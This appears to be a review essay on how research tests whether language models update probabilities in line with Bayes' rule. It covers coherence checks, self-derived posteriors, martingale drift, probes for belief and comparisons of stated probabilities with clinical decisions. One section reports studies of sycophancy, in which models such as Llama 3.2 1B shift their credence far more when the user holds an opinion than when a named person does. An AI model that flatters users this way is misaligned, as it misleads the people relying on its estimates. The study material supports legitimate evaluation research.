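Earlier researchers assumed that language models were too unreliable to manage their own beliefs in this game. One system, BED-LLM, asks the model only for simple probabilities, such as the probability that a given animal swims, and combines them in ordinary software. Filbry and colleagues compared BED-LLM with a single prompt that asked a reasoning model to do the whole task. The prompt worked about as well, so the extra software no longer seems necessary, at least for this game.

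### Coherent within one conversation

Comparing a system's answers with a posterior only makes sense if the answers form a probability distribution. Filbry and colleagues checked this for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-2.5-32B by looking for Dutch books in 30 sets of forecasting questions. Ten sets paired an event with its opposite, ten asked about increasingly demanding thresholds, and ten asked the same question in two wordings.

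When each question came in a separate conversation, the models broke the rules in more than half of cases for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that someone else would. It also gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass by a certain date, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%.

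When the questions were in the same conversation, the violation rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one set out of 30 for Gemma. Qwen also improved substantially.

The rates for separate conversations probably overestimate serious incoherence. The test counted any discrepancy, however small, and the models' answers varied randomly. Some of the paired events were also not exact opposites or equivalents. The test treated Elon Musk being removed as head of Tesla as the opposite of him staying in the job, although he could resign. It also treated courts "blocking" a rule and "striking it down" as the same event. Qwen gave these probabilities of 70% and 60%, which could both be right because a court can block a rule temporarily.

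The imperfect pairs appeared in both conditions, so they don't explain the improvement within a conversation. As in the stock experiment, the models may simply have made each answer fit the ones they could already see. Inconsistency between conversations doesn't matter in ProteinWorld, where the model states all its probabilities in one reply, but it would be a problem for an AI scientist working on a project for months. Filbry and colleagues recommend that such a system keep an explicit record of its beliefs.

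### Coin tosses without a stated prior

In the coin-flip study, Gupta and colleagues gave models much less information. They used small open models such as Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B, and measured the token probability of "heads" after phrases like "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Before being shown any tosses, every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt did little to change this. The versions without instruction training generally gave heads a probability of 60% to 80% regardless of the stated bias.

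Examples worked better than descriptions. Just three example tosses brought the models' predictions noticeably closer to the true bias, but even a hundred didn't make them match it completely.

Gupta and colleagues then examined how models update over a sequence of 100 coin tosses. The first 50 came from a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, and the rest from one that lands heads 25% of the time. A simple Bayesian estimate of the probability of heads is the count of heads divided by the total count, with heads and tails each starting at 1. To allow for forgetting, the researchers multiplied both counts by a factor γ before adding each new toss. With γ = 1, every toss counts equally. The best-fitting γ ranged from 0.31 for Gemma-2-2B-Instruct to 0.91 for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

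Gupta and colleagues describe this as Bayesian updating with a slight discount, but for some models the discount is severe. With a discount factor of γ, the combined weight of all past tosses levels off at 1 ÷ (1 − γ), which is about eight tosses for Llama-3.1-8B and fewer than two for its instruction-trained version. If the coin's bias never changed, discounting this heavily would mean ignoring nearly all of the evidence.

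But this coin did change, and a reasoner who suspected a switch would be right to discount old tosses. The models had no information about whether the coin could change, so the experiment can't distinguish faulty updating from a different assumption about the coin. This weakens the study's conclusion that the errors came mainly from bad priors.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, call the agreement with Bayes' rule "highly circumstantial". They showed coin tosses one at a time to seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%. The larger models responded more strongly, but their estimates often moved too far towards 0% or 100% when the correct estimate was still moderate.

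A second task shows that better inference about a hidden cause doesn't guarantee better predictions. The models saw up to 50 film ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types, then estimated the user's type and predicted the rating of another film. Samanta and colleagues measured the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the reference probabilities. From the smallest Llama model to the largest, the error fell from 0.61 to 0.45 for the user's type but rose from 0.28 to 0.53 for the predicted rating. Some of the error was unavoidable because the models received only the average ratings for each type, while the reference used the full distributions. The models also had to answer without reasoning first.

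### Leaving out part of the problem

Several newer tests also compute the right answer but leave out something that ProteinWorld provides. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) doesn't tell the model how the evidence relates to the outcome. The model sees a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features, and estimates the probability of a positive outcome in a new case. It has to discover that this probability depends only on how many features are present.

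With one feature or none, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed perfectly when they could reason. With more features, errors in their probabilities began to cause bad decisions. Some of these errors may reflect a reasonable difference in interpretation. The losses shrank when Sun and colleagues recalculated the reference on the assumption that it matters which features are present, not just how many.

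*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that leaves out one likelihood. One urn contains mostly red chips and the other mostly blue, in known proportions. The model learns the prior, sees one chip, and hears another participant report the colour of a second chip from the same urn. These reports are true 80% of the time, but the model has to estimate their reliability itself.

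Suppose 70% of the chips in the red urn and 30% of those in the blue urn are red, and the two urns are equally likely before a chip is reported to be red. If the report's reliability is q, the probability of a "red" report from the red urn is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q). The credence in the red urn should rise to 0.62 if q is 0.8 and to 0.70 if q is 1. If q is 0.5, the report is uninformative and the credence should stay at 0.50.

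Arnold and colleagues tested ten configurations of recent models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Nine of the ten combined the evidence correctly to within rounding, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 made sizeable errors. But some of the reliabilities they chose were questionable. One version of GPT-5.6, Terra, nearly always chose either 0.5 or 1. Another version, Luna, at high reasoning effort, chose exactly 0.5 in 46% of sessions when the prompt described the participant as Black and in 9% when it described the participant as white, although the chips and reports were equivalent.

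Someone with no idea how reliable a witness is could reasonably start with a value of 0.5, but the participant's race is no reason to discard a report. If the experimenters had supplied the reliability, nearly all of these configurations would have appeared to follow Bayes' rule very closely, and the experiment would not have revealed the bias.

The models did much better when they had evidence about the witness. In a longer version, Arnold and colleagues scored the stated reliability in each of twelve rounds and then revealed whether the report was true. Luna's average estimate rose from 0.51 to 0.76, and the difference between Black and white participants almost disappeared. A Bayesian who initially considered every reliability equally likely would expect to reach about 0.75 by the last round.

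In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) tested models without telling them the prior. They listed all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions for a very simple computer, gave shorter programs more prior weight, and calculated exactly what a series of examples implied about the next output. The models saw the examples and were told only that one fixed program had produced them.

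Some models answered as many as 92% of the queries correctly. Yet in 45 of the 46 configurations that revealed their probabilities, those probabilities were further from the reference than a baseline that picks each symbol at random. Ozelim and Zenil warn that this isn't evidence of irrationality, because the gap combines the models' updating with their own assumptions about which programs are likely. (Whether anyone should have to share the experimenters' prior is a separate dispute.)

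### Updating or calculating?

ProteinWorld is useful because it tests updating separately from background knowledge. A poor election forecast could come from ignorance of politics, but no model could have learned about Xylocorein in training. Gemma had all the information it needed when it gave that class a probability of 0.643 instead of 0.967, so the error must lie in how it used that information.

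This control requires the experimenter to do much of the work in advance. A biologist with a strange result has to think of possible explanations and judge how probable each one makes the result, whereas ProteinWorld lists every explanation and gives an exact method for calculating its likelihood. Experiments by Sun, Arnold and their colleagues suggest that strong models now make more of their mistakes in setting up the problem than in solving it.

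In ProteinWorld, the models also never have to revise an earlier belief, because the prompt at each step contains the original prior and all the results so far. They calculate each new posterior from scratch. In the four-class example, Gemma writes down the formula for a bell curve, works out four heights and divides each by the total, which a short computer program could also do.

The ProteinWorld prompt doesn't mention Bayes' rule or simulation, so the models chose a suitable method themselves, in addition to doing the arithmetic.

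An AI system that updates correctly on one form of a problem may also fail on another. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) trained a small network to recognise whether a rule on the numbers 0 to 15 always adds the same amount, wrapping round at 16, or pairs the numbers arbitrarily. If two examples both add the same amount, credence in the adding rule should rise from 0.50 to 0.94. The network learned to approximate these posteriors when it saw ordinary numbers. It failed completely when each problem replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols and gave a key to their order, although the correct posterior was unchanged.

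Someone who needs a posterior for a well-specified problem should let the model reason and run code. The same model may still update badly in an ordinary conversation, where evidence is mentioned in passing and nobody asks for a calculation.

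## Can an AI system's updating be judged by its own starting beliefs?

A tester can judge a system's updating by the system's own starting beliefs, but the result shows only whether its answers are consistent with each other, and consistent answers may still be badly wrong.

ProteinWorld had a computable answer because the experimenters wrote the prior. Few real questions come with a known prior. Suppose a buyer and a seller are haggling online over a sofa, and a system has to estimate how likely they are to agree. A tester could set the prior to the share of all negotiations on the site that end in a sale, the share for sofas, or the share for this seller. These rates may differ widely, and the laws of probability don't determine which one to use. The likelihoods are just as uncertain, because nobody has counted how often buyers who reach a deal ask about delivery.

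With a self-derived posterior, the tester doesn't have to choose a prior for the system. The tester asks the system for its own prior and likelihoods, applies Bayes' rule to them, and compares the result with the posterior the system reports.

Say the system starts with a credence of 0.3 that a buyer will agree to a deal. It estimates that 80% of buyers who agree ask about delivery, and that 40% of buyers who don't agree also ask. The buyer then asks about delivery.

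self-derived posterior = (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24 ÷ 0.52 = 0.46

The system reports 0.70. Its own likelihoods imply that the buyer's question is twice as probable if a deal is coming as if one isn't, so the system should have doubled the odds of a deal from 3:7 to 6:7. Instead, it multiplied them by more than five. The tester can detect this error without knowing the true chance of a deal.

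A system can also pass with very inaccurate likelihoods. Suppose a second system has the same prior of 0.3 but estimates that only 10% of successful buyers ask about delivery, compared with 90% of unsuccessful ones. Its self-derived posterior is 0.03 ÷ 0.66, or about 0.05, which is what it reports. If the first system's prior and likelihoods were accurate, the correct answer is 0.46, so the second system passes despite being further from the correct answer than the first system, which failed.

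### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to thousands of small updates. In one example, a speaker who has been discussing literature says "I prefer reading social observers" and then names a favourite author. The researchers measured the token probabilities of "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" with and without the stated preference, and the probability of that statement after each name.

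Nobody can list every author the speaker might name, so the researchers couldn't calculate the bottom line of Bayes' rule. They compared the options in pairs, which makes it cancel. For options c₁ and c₂ and evidence x,

expected update = log [P(x | c₁) ÷ P(x | c₂)]

observed update = log [P(c₁ | x) ÷ P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) ÷ P(c₂)]

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between the expected and observed updates across all comparisons. For the sofa, using natural logarithms, the expected update is 0.69 and the observed update is 1.69. For a perfect Bayesian, the two would always be equal, and the BCC would be 1.

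GPT-4o wrote the test material, which covered ten categories and gave 6,460 comparisons. Imran and colleagues used it to test models from five families. The models had been trained only to predict text, and the largest had just under 15 billion parameters. Every model scored above zero, and larger models generally scored higher. The smallest GPT-2 model scored 0.48 and the largest Qwen 2.5 model scored 0.74. Across models, the correlation between the BCC and the logarithm of the number of parameters was 0.91.

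Even the largest Qwen model moved in the expected direction only 76% of the time, where chance would give about 50%. It also moved too little: the slope of its observed updates against the expected ones was 0.48 instead of 1, and every other model's slope was below 1 too. The BCC doesn't measure this, because a correlation ignores scale. A system that always moved half as far as it should in log odds would go from 0.30 to 0.38 in the sofa case, instead of 0.46, and would still have a perfect BCC.

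Measuring the error directly has a different problem. If a model gives every token the same probability, its expected and observed updates are both zero, so its average squared error is zero even though its predictions are uninformative. An earlier version of *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* used this measure and found that larger models were less Bayesian. Changing the measure reversed the paper's main finding. Reporting both the slope and the BCC would be safer than reporting either alone.

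### When the inconsistent answer is better

The first system's four numbers can't all be right, but the mismatch doesn't show which one is wrong. Suppose only 15% of unsuccessful buyers ask about delivery, rather than the 40% the system estimated. The correct posterior is then 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.105), or about 0.70, which is what the system reported. Replacing its answer with the 0.46 derived from its own estimates would make the system consistent but less accurate.

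In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) tested several ways for language models to incorporate evidence into their probabilities. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a rule of thumb learned in training. The rules of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian updating. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are wrong. Exact updating carries those errors into the posterior, whereas a learned rule may partly correct for them.

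Chen and colleagues measure the departure from Bayes' rule by what they call the information processing gap. The idea goes back to Arnold Zellner, who in 1988 described updating as a process that turns a prior and a likelihood into a posterior. Zellner showed that Bayes' rule loses none of the input information. Any other rule loses KL(q ‖ p), where q is the reported posterior and p is the self-derived one. The first system loses 0.12, and the second loses almost nothing.

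*From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) points out that this loss measures coherence with the prior and likelihood, not closeness to the truth. The special status of Bayes' rule here also depends on Zellner's way of measuring information. Chen and colleagues offer their gap as a diagnostic, which is probably its best use. A large gap indicates that something in the system needs attention, but the developer still has to find out whether the problem is in the updating or in the stated likelihoods.

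### Predictable drift

A coherent agent can expect its credence to change, but it can't expect its credence to rise or fall on average. This provides another test, which doesn't require the system to state any likelihoods.

In the sofa case, the first system's own numbers give a 0.52 chance that the buyer will ask about delivery, which should raise its credence to 0.46. They give a 0.48 chance that the buyer won't, which should lower it to 0.06 ÷ 0.48, or 0.125. The average of the two possible credences, weighted by their chances, is

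0.52 × 0.46 + 0.48 × 0.125 = 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30

This equals the prior, as it would with any coherent set of probabilities. The probability of the question times the probability of a deal given the question is the probability of both. Adding the probability of a deal without the question gives the total probability of a deal. An agent that expected to be more confident tomorrow would already have a reason to be more confident today. Mathematicians call a sequence a martingale if its expected next value always equals its current one.

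Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, explain the test with a drug trial in which 50 of 100 patients have reported their results. A company asks a language model to generate the other 50 results one at a time, each conditional on all the earlier ones. The generated results contain no new information about the drug, so over many runs the model's average prediction for patient 100 should be the same as for patient 51. If it isn't, the model has in effect learned from its own generated results, which Falck and colleagues call introspective hallucination.

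Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three artificial problems. The models' predictions stayed stable over short sequences but drifted over longer ones. Their uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data in the way a Bayesian reasoner's would. The researchers concluded that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt, is not Bayesian.

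However, their test requires more than coherence. The sofa calculation tracks credence in one fixed statement, while the trial involves a series of different patients. Coherence requires an agent to make the same average prediction for each patient only if the agent believes their order doesn't matter. A forecaster who has seen January's temperatures can coherently expect warmer days later in the series. The company knows order is irrelevant in a randomised trial, but a model that sees only a string of numbers may reasonably suspect a trend.

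In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They asked two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, to answer the same question repeatedly in one sequence, and recorded the token probabilities of the options before each answer. In an example with Llama, the probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. The early drift shrank when they began the sequence with a few answers that the model had given in separate runs. Fine-tuning the models to match their early probabilities to their later ones reduced the drift further.

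Settled probabilities were not necessarily better. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked normally, but its settled probabilities favoured the right answer only 50% of the time. Telling the model to produce a sequence of answers had evidently changed more than their consistency. Starting with five separate answers restored accuracy to 78%, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.127 to 0.197. The fine-tuned model with five starting answers did best, with an ECE of 0.067, compared with 0.107 for the original model asked normally.

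Kim and colleagues describe the martingale property as necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian belief, and say it doesn't guarantee good calibration. For example, a system that always answers 50% satisfies the property because its answer never changes, even when 50% is a poor estimate.

### When the evidence is the user's opinion

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree too readily with its user. Researchers often test for it by stating an opinion and checking whether the model's answer changes. But a user who says "I believe they'll reach a deal" may know something the model doesn't, so the user's opinion can be evidence the model should consider.

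In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) try to separate the two effects. They asked models to predict how conversations would end, whether people would find actions moral, and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country. Each model gave three posteriors: one from the evidence alone, one after reading that a named person believed the outcome would occur, and one after reading the same opinion from the user, with "I" in place of the name. They measured sycophancy as how much more the posterior moved for "I" than for the named person.

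The table gives some of the average shifts in log odds. The last column shows how the extra shift for the user would change a credence of 0.46.

| | Shift for a named person's opinion | Extra shift when the opinion is the user's | 0.46 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 0.73 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
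| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.48 |

Most of GPT-4o mini's shift would have happened no matter who held the opinion. A test without the named person would have counted the whole shift as sycophancy.

Atwell and colleagues also compared the models' answers with their self-derived posteriors. The user's opinion usually increased a model's error if the model had already moved too far on the evidence, and reduced it if the model had moved too little. This is mostly arithmetic, because an upward push moves a low estimate closer to the target and a high one further away. Atwell and colleagues describe the improvements as right for the wrong reason.

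But this comparison can make a model appear to err when it correctly treats the user's opinion as informative, because the self-derived posterior accounts only for the original evidence. It would be better to also ask the model how often a user would express this belief if a deal were coming, and how often if it weren't. If the answers were 60% and 30%, the opinion should double the odds and raise a credence of 0.46 to 0.63. If users were equally likely to express the belief either way, the model's credence shouldn't change.

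A user's opinion deserves more weight than a stranger's when the user has relevant information that isn't in the prompt. Someone haggling over a sofa knows how much they can spend, and someone asking about manners in their own country has probably seen more of those manners than the model's evidence describes. The opinion deserves less weight if the user badly wants a particular outcome. It also deserves less if the user formed it by reading the same messages as the model, because the model would then count those messages twice.

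BASIL's prompts don't establish that the user is better informed than the named person. A model might infer that the user is closer to the events, which could justify a small difference, but hardly one as large as Llama's jump from 0.46 to 0.73.

Atwell and colleagues then fine-tuned that Llama model on the answers that best matched its self-derived posteriors. The extra shift for the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12. But the shift for a named person rose from −0.04 to 0.66, so the model stopped favouring the user largely by deferring more to other people. Its total shift fell by only about a third.

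### Doctors who operate and nurses who don't

A self-derived posterior also allows a fair comparison between people and models, even when they start from different beliefs. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) repeated a set of experiments that Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji published in 2019. In the experiments, a man and a woman work at the same hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. The participant estimates how likely each is to be the doctor, learns that one of them recently performed surgery, and estimates again. At the beginning or the end, the participant also estimates what percentage of doctors and nurses of that person's gender perform surgery.

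Vitali and Banaji compared the original data from 294 people with 420 sessions each of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models. People's posteriors were close to those that Bayes' rule gives from their own estimates. The models' posteriors were also close, but in at least 99% of sessions the models said that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. Under Bayes' rule, that estimate means whoever performed the surgery must be the doctor, whatever the prior.

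Claude's answers depended heavily on the order of the questions. When it gave the likelihoods first, all 210 of its posteriors were exactly 100%. When it gave the likelihoods last, its median posterior was 95%, which is lower than its own stated likelihoods imply. GPT-4o also showed a large order effect, and people showed a smaller one.

The 95% may still have been a reasonable answer. If the prior that the woman is the doctor is one third, and 30% of female doctors and 1% of female nurses perform surgery, then learning that she performed the surgery raises the probability that she is the doctor to about 94%. If Claude had rounded the 1% down to 0%, the calculated posterior would have been 100%, and Claude would have appeared to update too little, although the only error was in the rounding.

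In a second experiment, the models made similar estimates about a pilot and a flight attendant. They then rated "Person X", who had said that a man was more likely to be a doctor than a woman after learning that both had performed surgery. On seven-point scales for fairness, justice, accuracy and intelligence, people's median ratings were 3 or 4, GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models had just used gender differences between professions in their own estimates.

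The charge is weaker than it looks, because the likelihoods the models gave in the first experiment imply that anyone who has performed surgery is certainly a doctor. On those likelihoods, the man and the woman are equally likely to be doctors, and Person X is wrong. People have less of an excuse, because they tended to think that some nurses perform surgery. The models' likelihoods can justify their low accuracy ratings, but don't explain why the models judged Person X's intelligence just as harshly.

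### One state of belief, or several?

Claude's order effect illustrates the main objection to self-derived posteriors. The prior, the likelihoods and the reported posterior need to come from the same state of belief, but answers to separate questions may not. Imran and colleagues deliberately used a separate copy of the model for each number.

A mismatch can then arise even when the system updates correctly. If the first system had answered the same questions slightly differently, giving a prior of 0.4 and likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2, its self-derived posterior would have been 0.73, close to its reported 0.70. A tester should therefore ask for each number several times and check how much the self-derived posterior varies before treating a gap as an updating error.

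Averaging over many items doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Random error in the measured likelihoods makes the slope between expected and observed updates look flatter than it is, so some of the under-updating that Imran and colleagues found could come from this error. They report that the slope was lower for less probable evidence, and they suspect that measurement error is related to this.

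Using token probabilities adds a further difficulty. In the novelist example, the likelihood is the probability that the remark about social observers follows the author's name, and the posterior is the probability that the name follows the remark, so the two are measured on different texts. People may explain a choice they have announced differently from the way they lead up to one, so even a perfect predictor of text could have a BCC below 1.

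The wording of the request can matter as much as the choice of model. Atwell and colleagues sometimes asked the model how many times out of ten it would call a statement true, instead of asking for the statement's probability. When the prompt contained no opinion, Phi-4's average distance from its self-derived posterior rose from 0.257 to 0.512 under this wording, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 0.269 to 0.498.

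If the tester asks for all the numbers in one conversation, the model can make its later numbers fit its earlier ones, which may be all that Claude's 210 answers of 100% show. Asking in separate conversations avoids this problem, but the numbers may then not reflect a single set of beliefs.

Atwell and colleagues reply that they make no claim about a model's internal states. They treat the stated probabilities as commitments that a user may rely on, wherever they came from. This is a good reply from the user's point of view, since someone who receives a prior of 0.3, likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.4, and a posterior of 0.70 has received inconsistent advice. But the inconsistency doesn't show that the updating was at fault, and training a model to remove it could simply teach the model to state numbers that agree.

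Some researchers look for evidence beyond the probabilities a model states. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026) checks whether the probabilities that models give for medical diagnoses fit the models' decisions. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* takes a more direct approach. It decodes a model's estimates of a traveller's preferences from its internal activations, calculates which flight those estimates favour, and compares that flight with the model's own recommendation.

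One version of a small model, trained to imitate an ideal Bayesian assistant, agreed with the assistant's recommendations 84% of the time, about as often as its decoded estimates allowed. Another version, trained on the travellers' actual choices, agreed 69% of the time, although its decoded estimates contained enough information to do better. Its recommendations fell short partly because it made poor use of what it had inferred about the traveller.

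## Do these tests reveal what a system believes and how it reasons?

These tests only partly reveal what a system believes and how it reasons. The strongest models' stated probabilities predict their decisions fairly well, which is some evidence that these probabilities work like beliefs. But matching the ideal reasoner's answers doesn't show that a system used Bayesian reasoning, because very different processes can give the same answers.

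### Do language models have credences?

So far, "belief" has meant only an elicited probability. Philosophers often use the word in a stronger sense, for a state of mind that combines with the agent's desires to cause its actions. Keeling and Street (2024) defend three claims about whether language models have credences in this sense in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*.

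Their first claim is that researchers who attribute confidence to models usually mean it literally. "The model is 75% confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*" is about who made a film, whereas a token probability concerns which word comes next. Many researchers also want models to be honest about their own confidence, which calibration doesn't guarantee, because a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a well-calibrated person.

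Keeling and Street also claim that models plausibly have credences, or degrees of confidence, but that the evidence is inconclusive. Credences would explain some abilities, such as navigating an environment described only in text, but statistical patterns in language might explain them too. Better evidence comes from probes, small programs that researchers train to read information from a model's internal activations. Probes can predict better than chance whether the sentence a model is processing is true. But probes would also succeed if the model had desires that were stronger for true statements, and a true-or-false signal is not a degree of confidence.

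Finally, Keeling and Street claim that even if models have credences, the usual ways of measuring them may not work. Repeated sampling, for example, depends on temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's output is. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the probabilities are 0.75 for "yes" and 0.25 for "no", a ratio of 3 to 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the ratio to 9 to 1, so 90% of the samples are "yes". Raising it to 2 instead takes the square root of the original ratio, so about 63% are "yes". Changing the temperature presumably doesn't change what the model believes. Keeling and Street accept that a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, avoids the distortion if the sampling method excludes no tokens. But even then, they see no established reason why the share of "yes" answers should equal a credence.

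Researchers who infer a model's credence from its token probabilities need a rule for converting one into the other. Suppose a model is asked a yes-or-no question, and the probability that its next token is "Yes" is 0.50, "Sure" 0.10, "No" 0.20 and "Probably" 0.15, with the rest on irrelevant words. Counting only "Yes" gives a credence of 0.50. Adding "Sure", which means the same, gives 0.60, and dividing that by the total for "Yes", "Sure" and "No" gives 0.75. But this calculation leaves out "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the question, and it isn't clear how to combine a 15% chance of saying "Probably" with a 60% chance of saying yes. Rewording the question would also change all of these numbers.

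Keeling and Street object to relying on stated confidence because the model draws the number at random from several it could have given. This is the easiest objection to answer, since a tester can repeat the question and see how much the number varies. In the stock experiment, GPT-OSS-120B nearly always gave the same number again. But a stable number can also come from habit, which seems to be what happened with the model that gave nearly 100% confidence for almost every answer.

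### Looking for beliefs inside the model

An economist can encourage people to report their credences honestly by paying them according to a proper scoring rule. This doesn't work on a language model, which can't receive the money and may not be motivated by it. But researchers can read and edit every activation in an open model, which they can't do with a brain. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) therefore look for beliefs inside the model, and propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet, to some degree, to count as a belief.

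| Condition | What it requires | Why it isn't enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation marks true sentences as true, on subjects the model should know about | Other properties coincide with truth on the test sentences, such as being easy to verify online |
| Coherence | It respects logic and doesn't change when a sentence is reworded | "True in a certain fictional world" is coherent too |
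| Uniformity | One method of decoding it works across subjects | The method could be tracking something else in every subject, such as familiarity |
| Use | The model relies on it to decide what to write | Nobody understands a model's overall procedure well enough to say what each belief should lead it to write |

Earlier research shows why one condition isn't enough. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes for accuracy alone, and the probes were right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to 40–60%. The probes had evidently learned something that matched truth only in the original sentences. Marks and Tegmark also found some evidence against uniformity, since models may represent truth differently in plain and negated statements about the same cities.

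Researchers can test whether a model uses its internal representation of truth by editing the activations that seem to mark a sentence as true so that they mark it as false, then checking whether the model's answers change accordingly. Herrmann and Levinstein preferred this approach partly because, in 2024, they thought models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. That reason is weaker now that models carry out long computing tasks. Herrmann and Levinstein also leave open whether beliefs must change rationally over time, so their conditions for belief don't settle whether a model that updates badly has beliefs.

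### Comparing what a model says with what it does

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, test whether a model uses its stated beliefs, without looking inside the model. They describe a patient and ask the model for the probability that the patient has a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they give the same description and ask for a diagnosis. The model can't see its earlier answer, so it can't simply make the two answers match.

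Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it, so the model is perfectly calibrated. When asked for decisions, it diagnoses heart disease in 40 of the 100. If the 30% reflected everything the model could tell about these patients, about 12 of those 40 would have the disease. If 24 of them do, the model fits Yamin and colleagues' description of models that "know more than they say", because its decisions contain information that its stated probabilities left out.

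Their first condition, independence, rules this out. Among patients with the same stated probability, the decision must not help predict who is ill:

Pr(ill | stated probability, decision) = Pr(ill | stated probability)

A model could satisfy this condition by stating random numbers and making random decisions. The second condition, monotonicity, therefore requires decisions to follow the stated probabilities. For each possible decision, let d be its value when the patient is ill minus its value when the patient is healthy. As the stated probability of illness rises, the average d of the model's decisions must not fall, and it must rise whenever the mix of decisions changes.

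For example, let d be 1 for diagnosing illness, 0.5 for declining to diagnose and 0 for diagnosing health. Among patients with a stated probability of 20%, the model chooses these options 10%, 30% and 60% of the time, for an average d of 0.25. Among patients at 60%, it chooses them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and the average rises to 0.65. The tester doesn't know the model's values, so a program searches for any set of values under which the average rises with the stated probability, and the model fails only if none exists.

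Both conditions hold for any agent that maximises expected utility minus a penalty, which can represent randomness, caution or a preference for some default behaviour. This includes agents that make mistakes but make better decisions more often. The one important restriction is that a decision's value may depend on whether the patient is ill, but not on anything else in the description. Without this restriction, any set of decisions would be consistent with any beliefs. For example, a model might diagnose heart disease in everyone over 50 because its utility is higher when it gives that diagnosis to people of that age, whether or not it believes they are ill.

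Yamin and colleagues then prove that nothing beyond these two conditions can be tested from outside the model without assumptions about what it values. If the data satisfy both conditions, some agent that really held the stated probabilities would have produced exactly the same data, so no further analysis of those probabilities, decisions and outcomes could distinguish the model from that agent. The proof in this direction allows a slightly wider class of agents.

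### What the clinical tests found

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and the smaller Llama 4 Scout. Two of the four medical tasks used real records of heart disease and diabetes. The other two used simulated cases of children with a fever or unexplained crying, generated from a probability model that an expert in paediatric medicine built. Each task had 200 cases, which the researchers gave to each model five times.

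The researchers measured how much information the stated probabilities left out by training a program to predict illness, first from the stated probability alone and then from the stated probability and the decision. The first two columns of the table show how much adding the decision reduced the program's squared error. To test monotonicity, they sorted the stated probabilities into five groups and found the smallest rise in average d from one group to the next, using the values most favourable to the model. A negative figure means that average d fell between two groups, which violates monotonicity.

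| | Error reduction, average of four tasks | Error reduction, heart disease | Smallest rise, average of four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 9.9% | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 22.4% | 0.112 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 18.4% | 0.052 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 14.6% | 0.074 |

In a separate statistical test, every model violated independence on every task, but most of the violations were small. The average violations for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning were not clearly different from zero. The largest violation was Llama's on diabetes, where its decisions reduced the error by about 30%. Recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't restore independence, which makes sense because relabelling forecasts can't add information.

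The models did better on monotonicity. Of the 16 combinations of model and task, nine showed a clear rise throughout and six were consistent with a flat stretch. The only clear violation, Llama on the fever task at −0.011, is not visible in the table's average.

A model can violate independence without hiding anything. Suppose its credences for a group of patients range from 0.25 to 0.35, but it rounds them all to 30% when asked. If its decisions depend on the unrounded credences, it will diagnose illness more often in the patients who are more likely to have it, and so violate independence. Random variation in the stated number would have the same effect. The results therefore show that the stated probability isn't exactly the credence behind the decisions, but for the stronger models it could be close.

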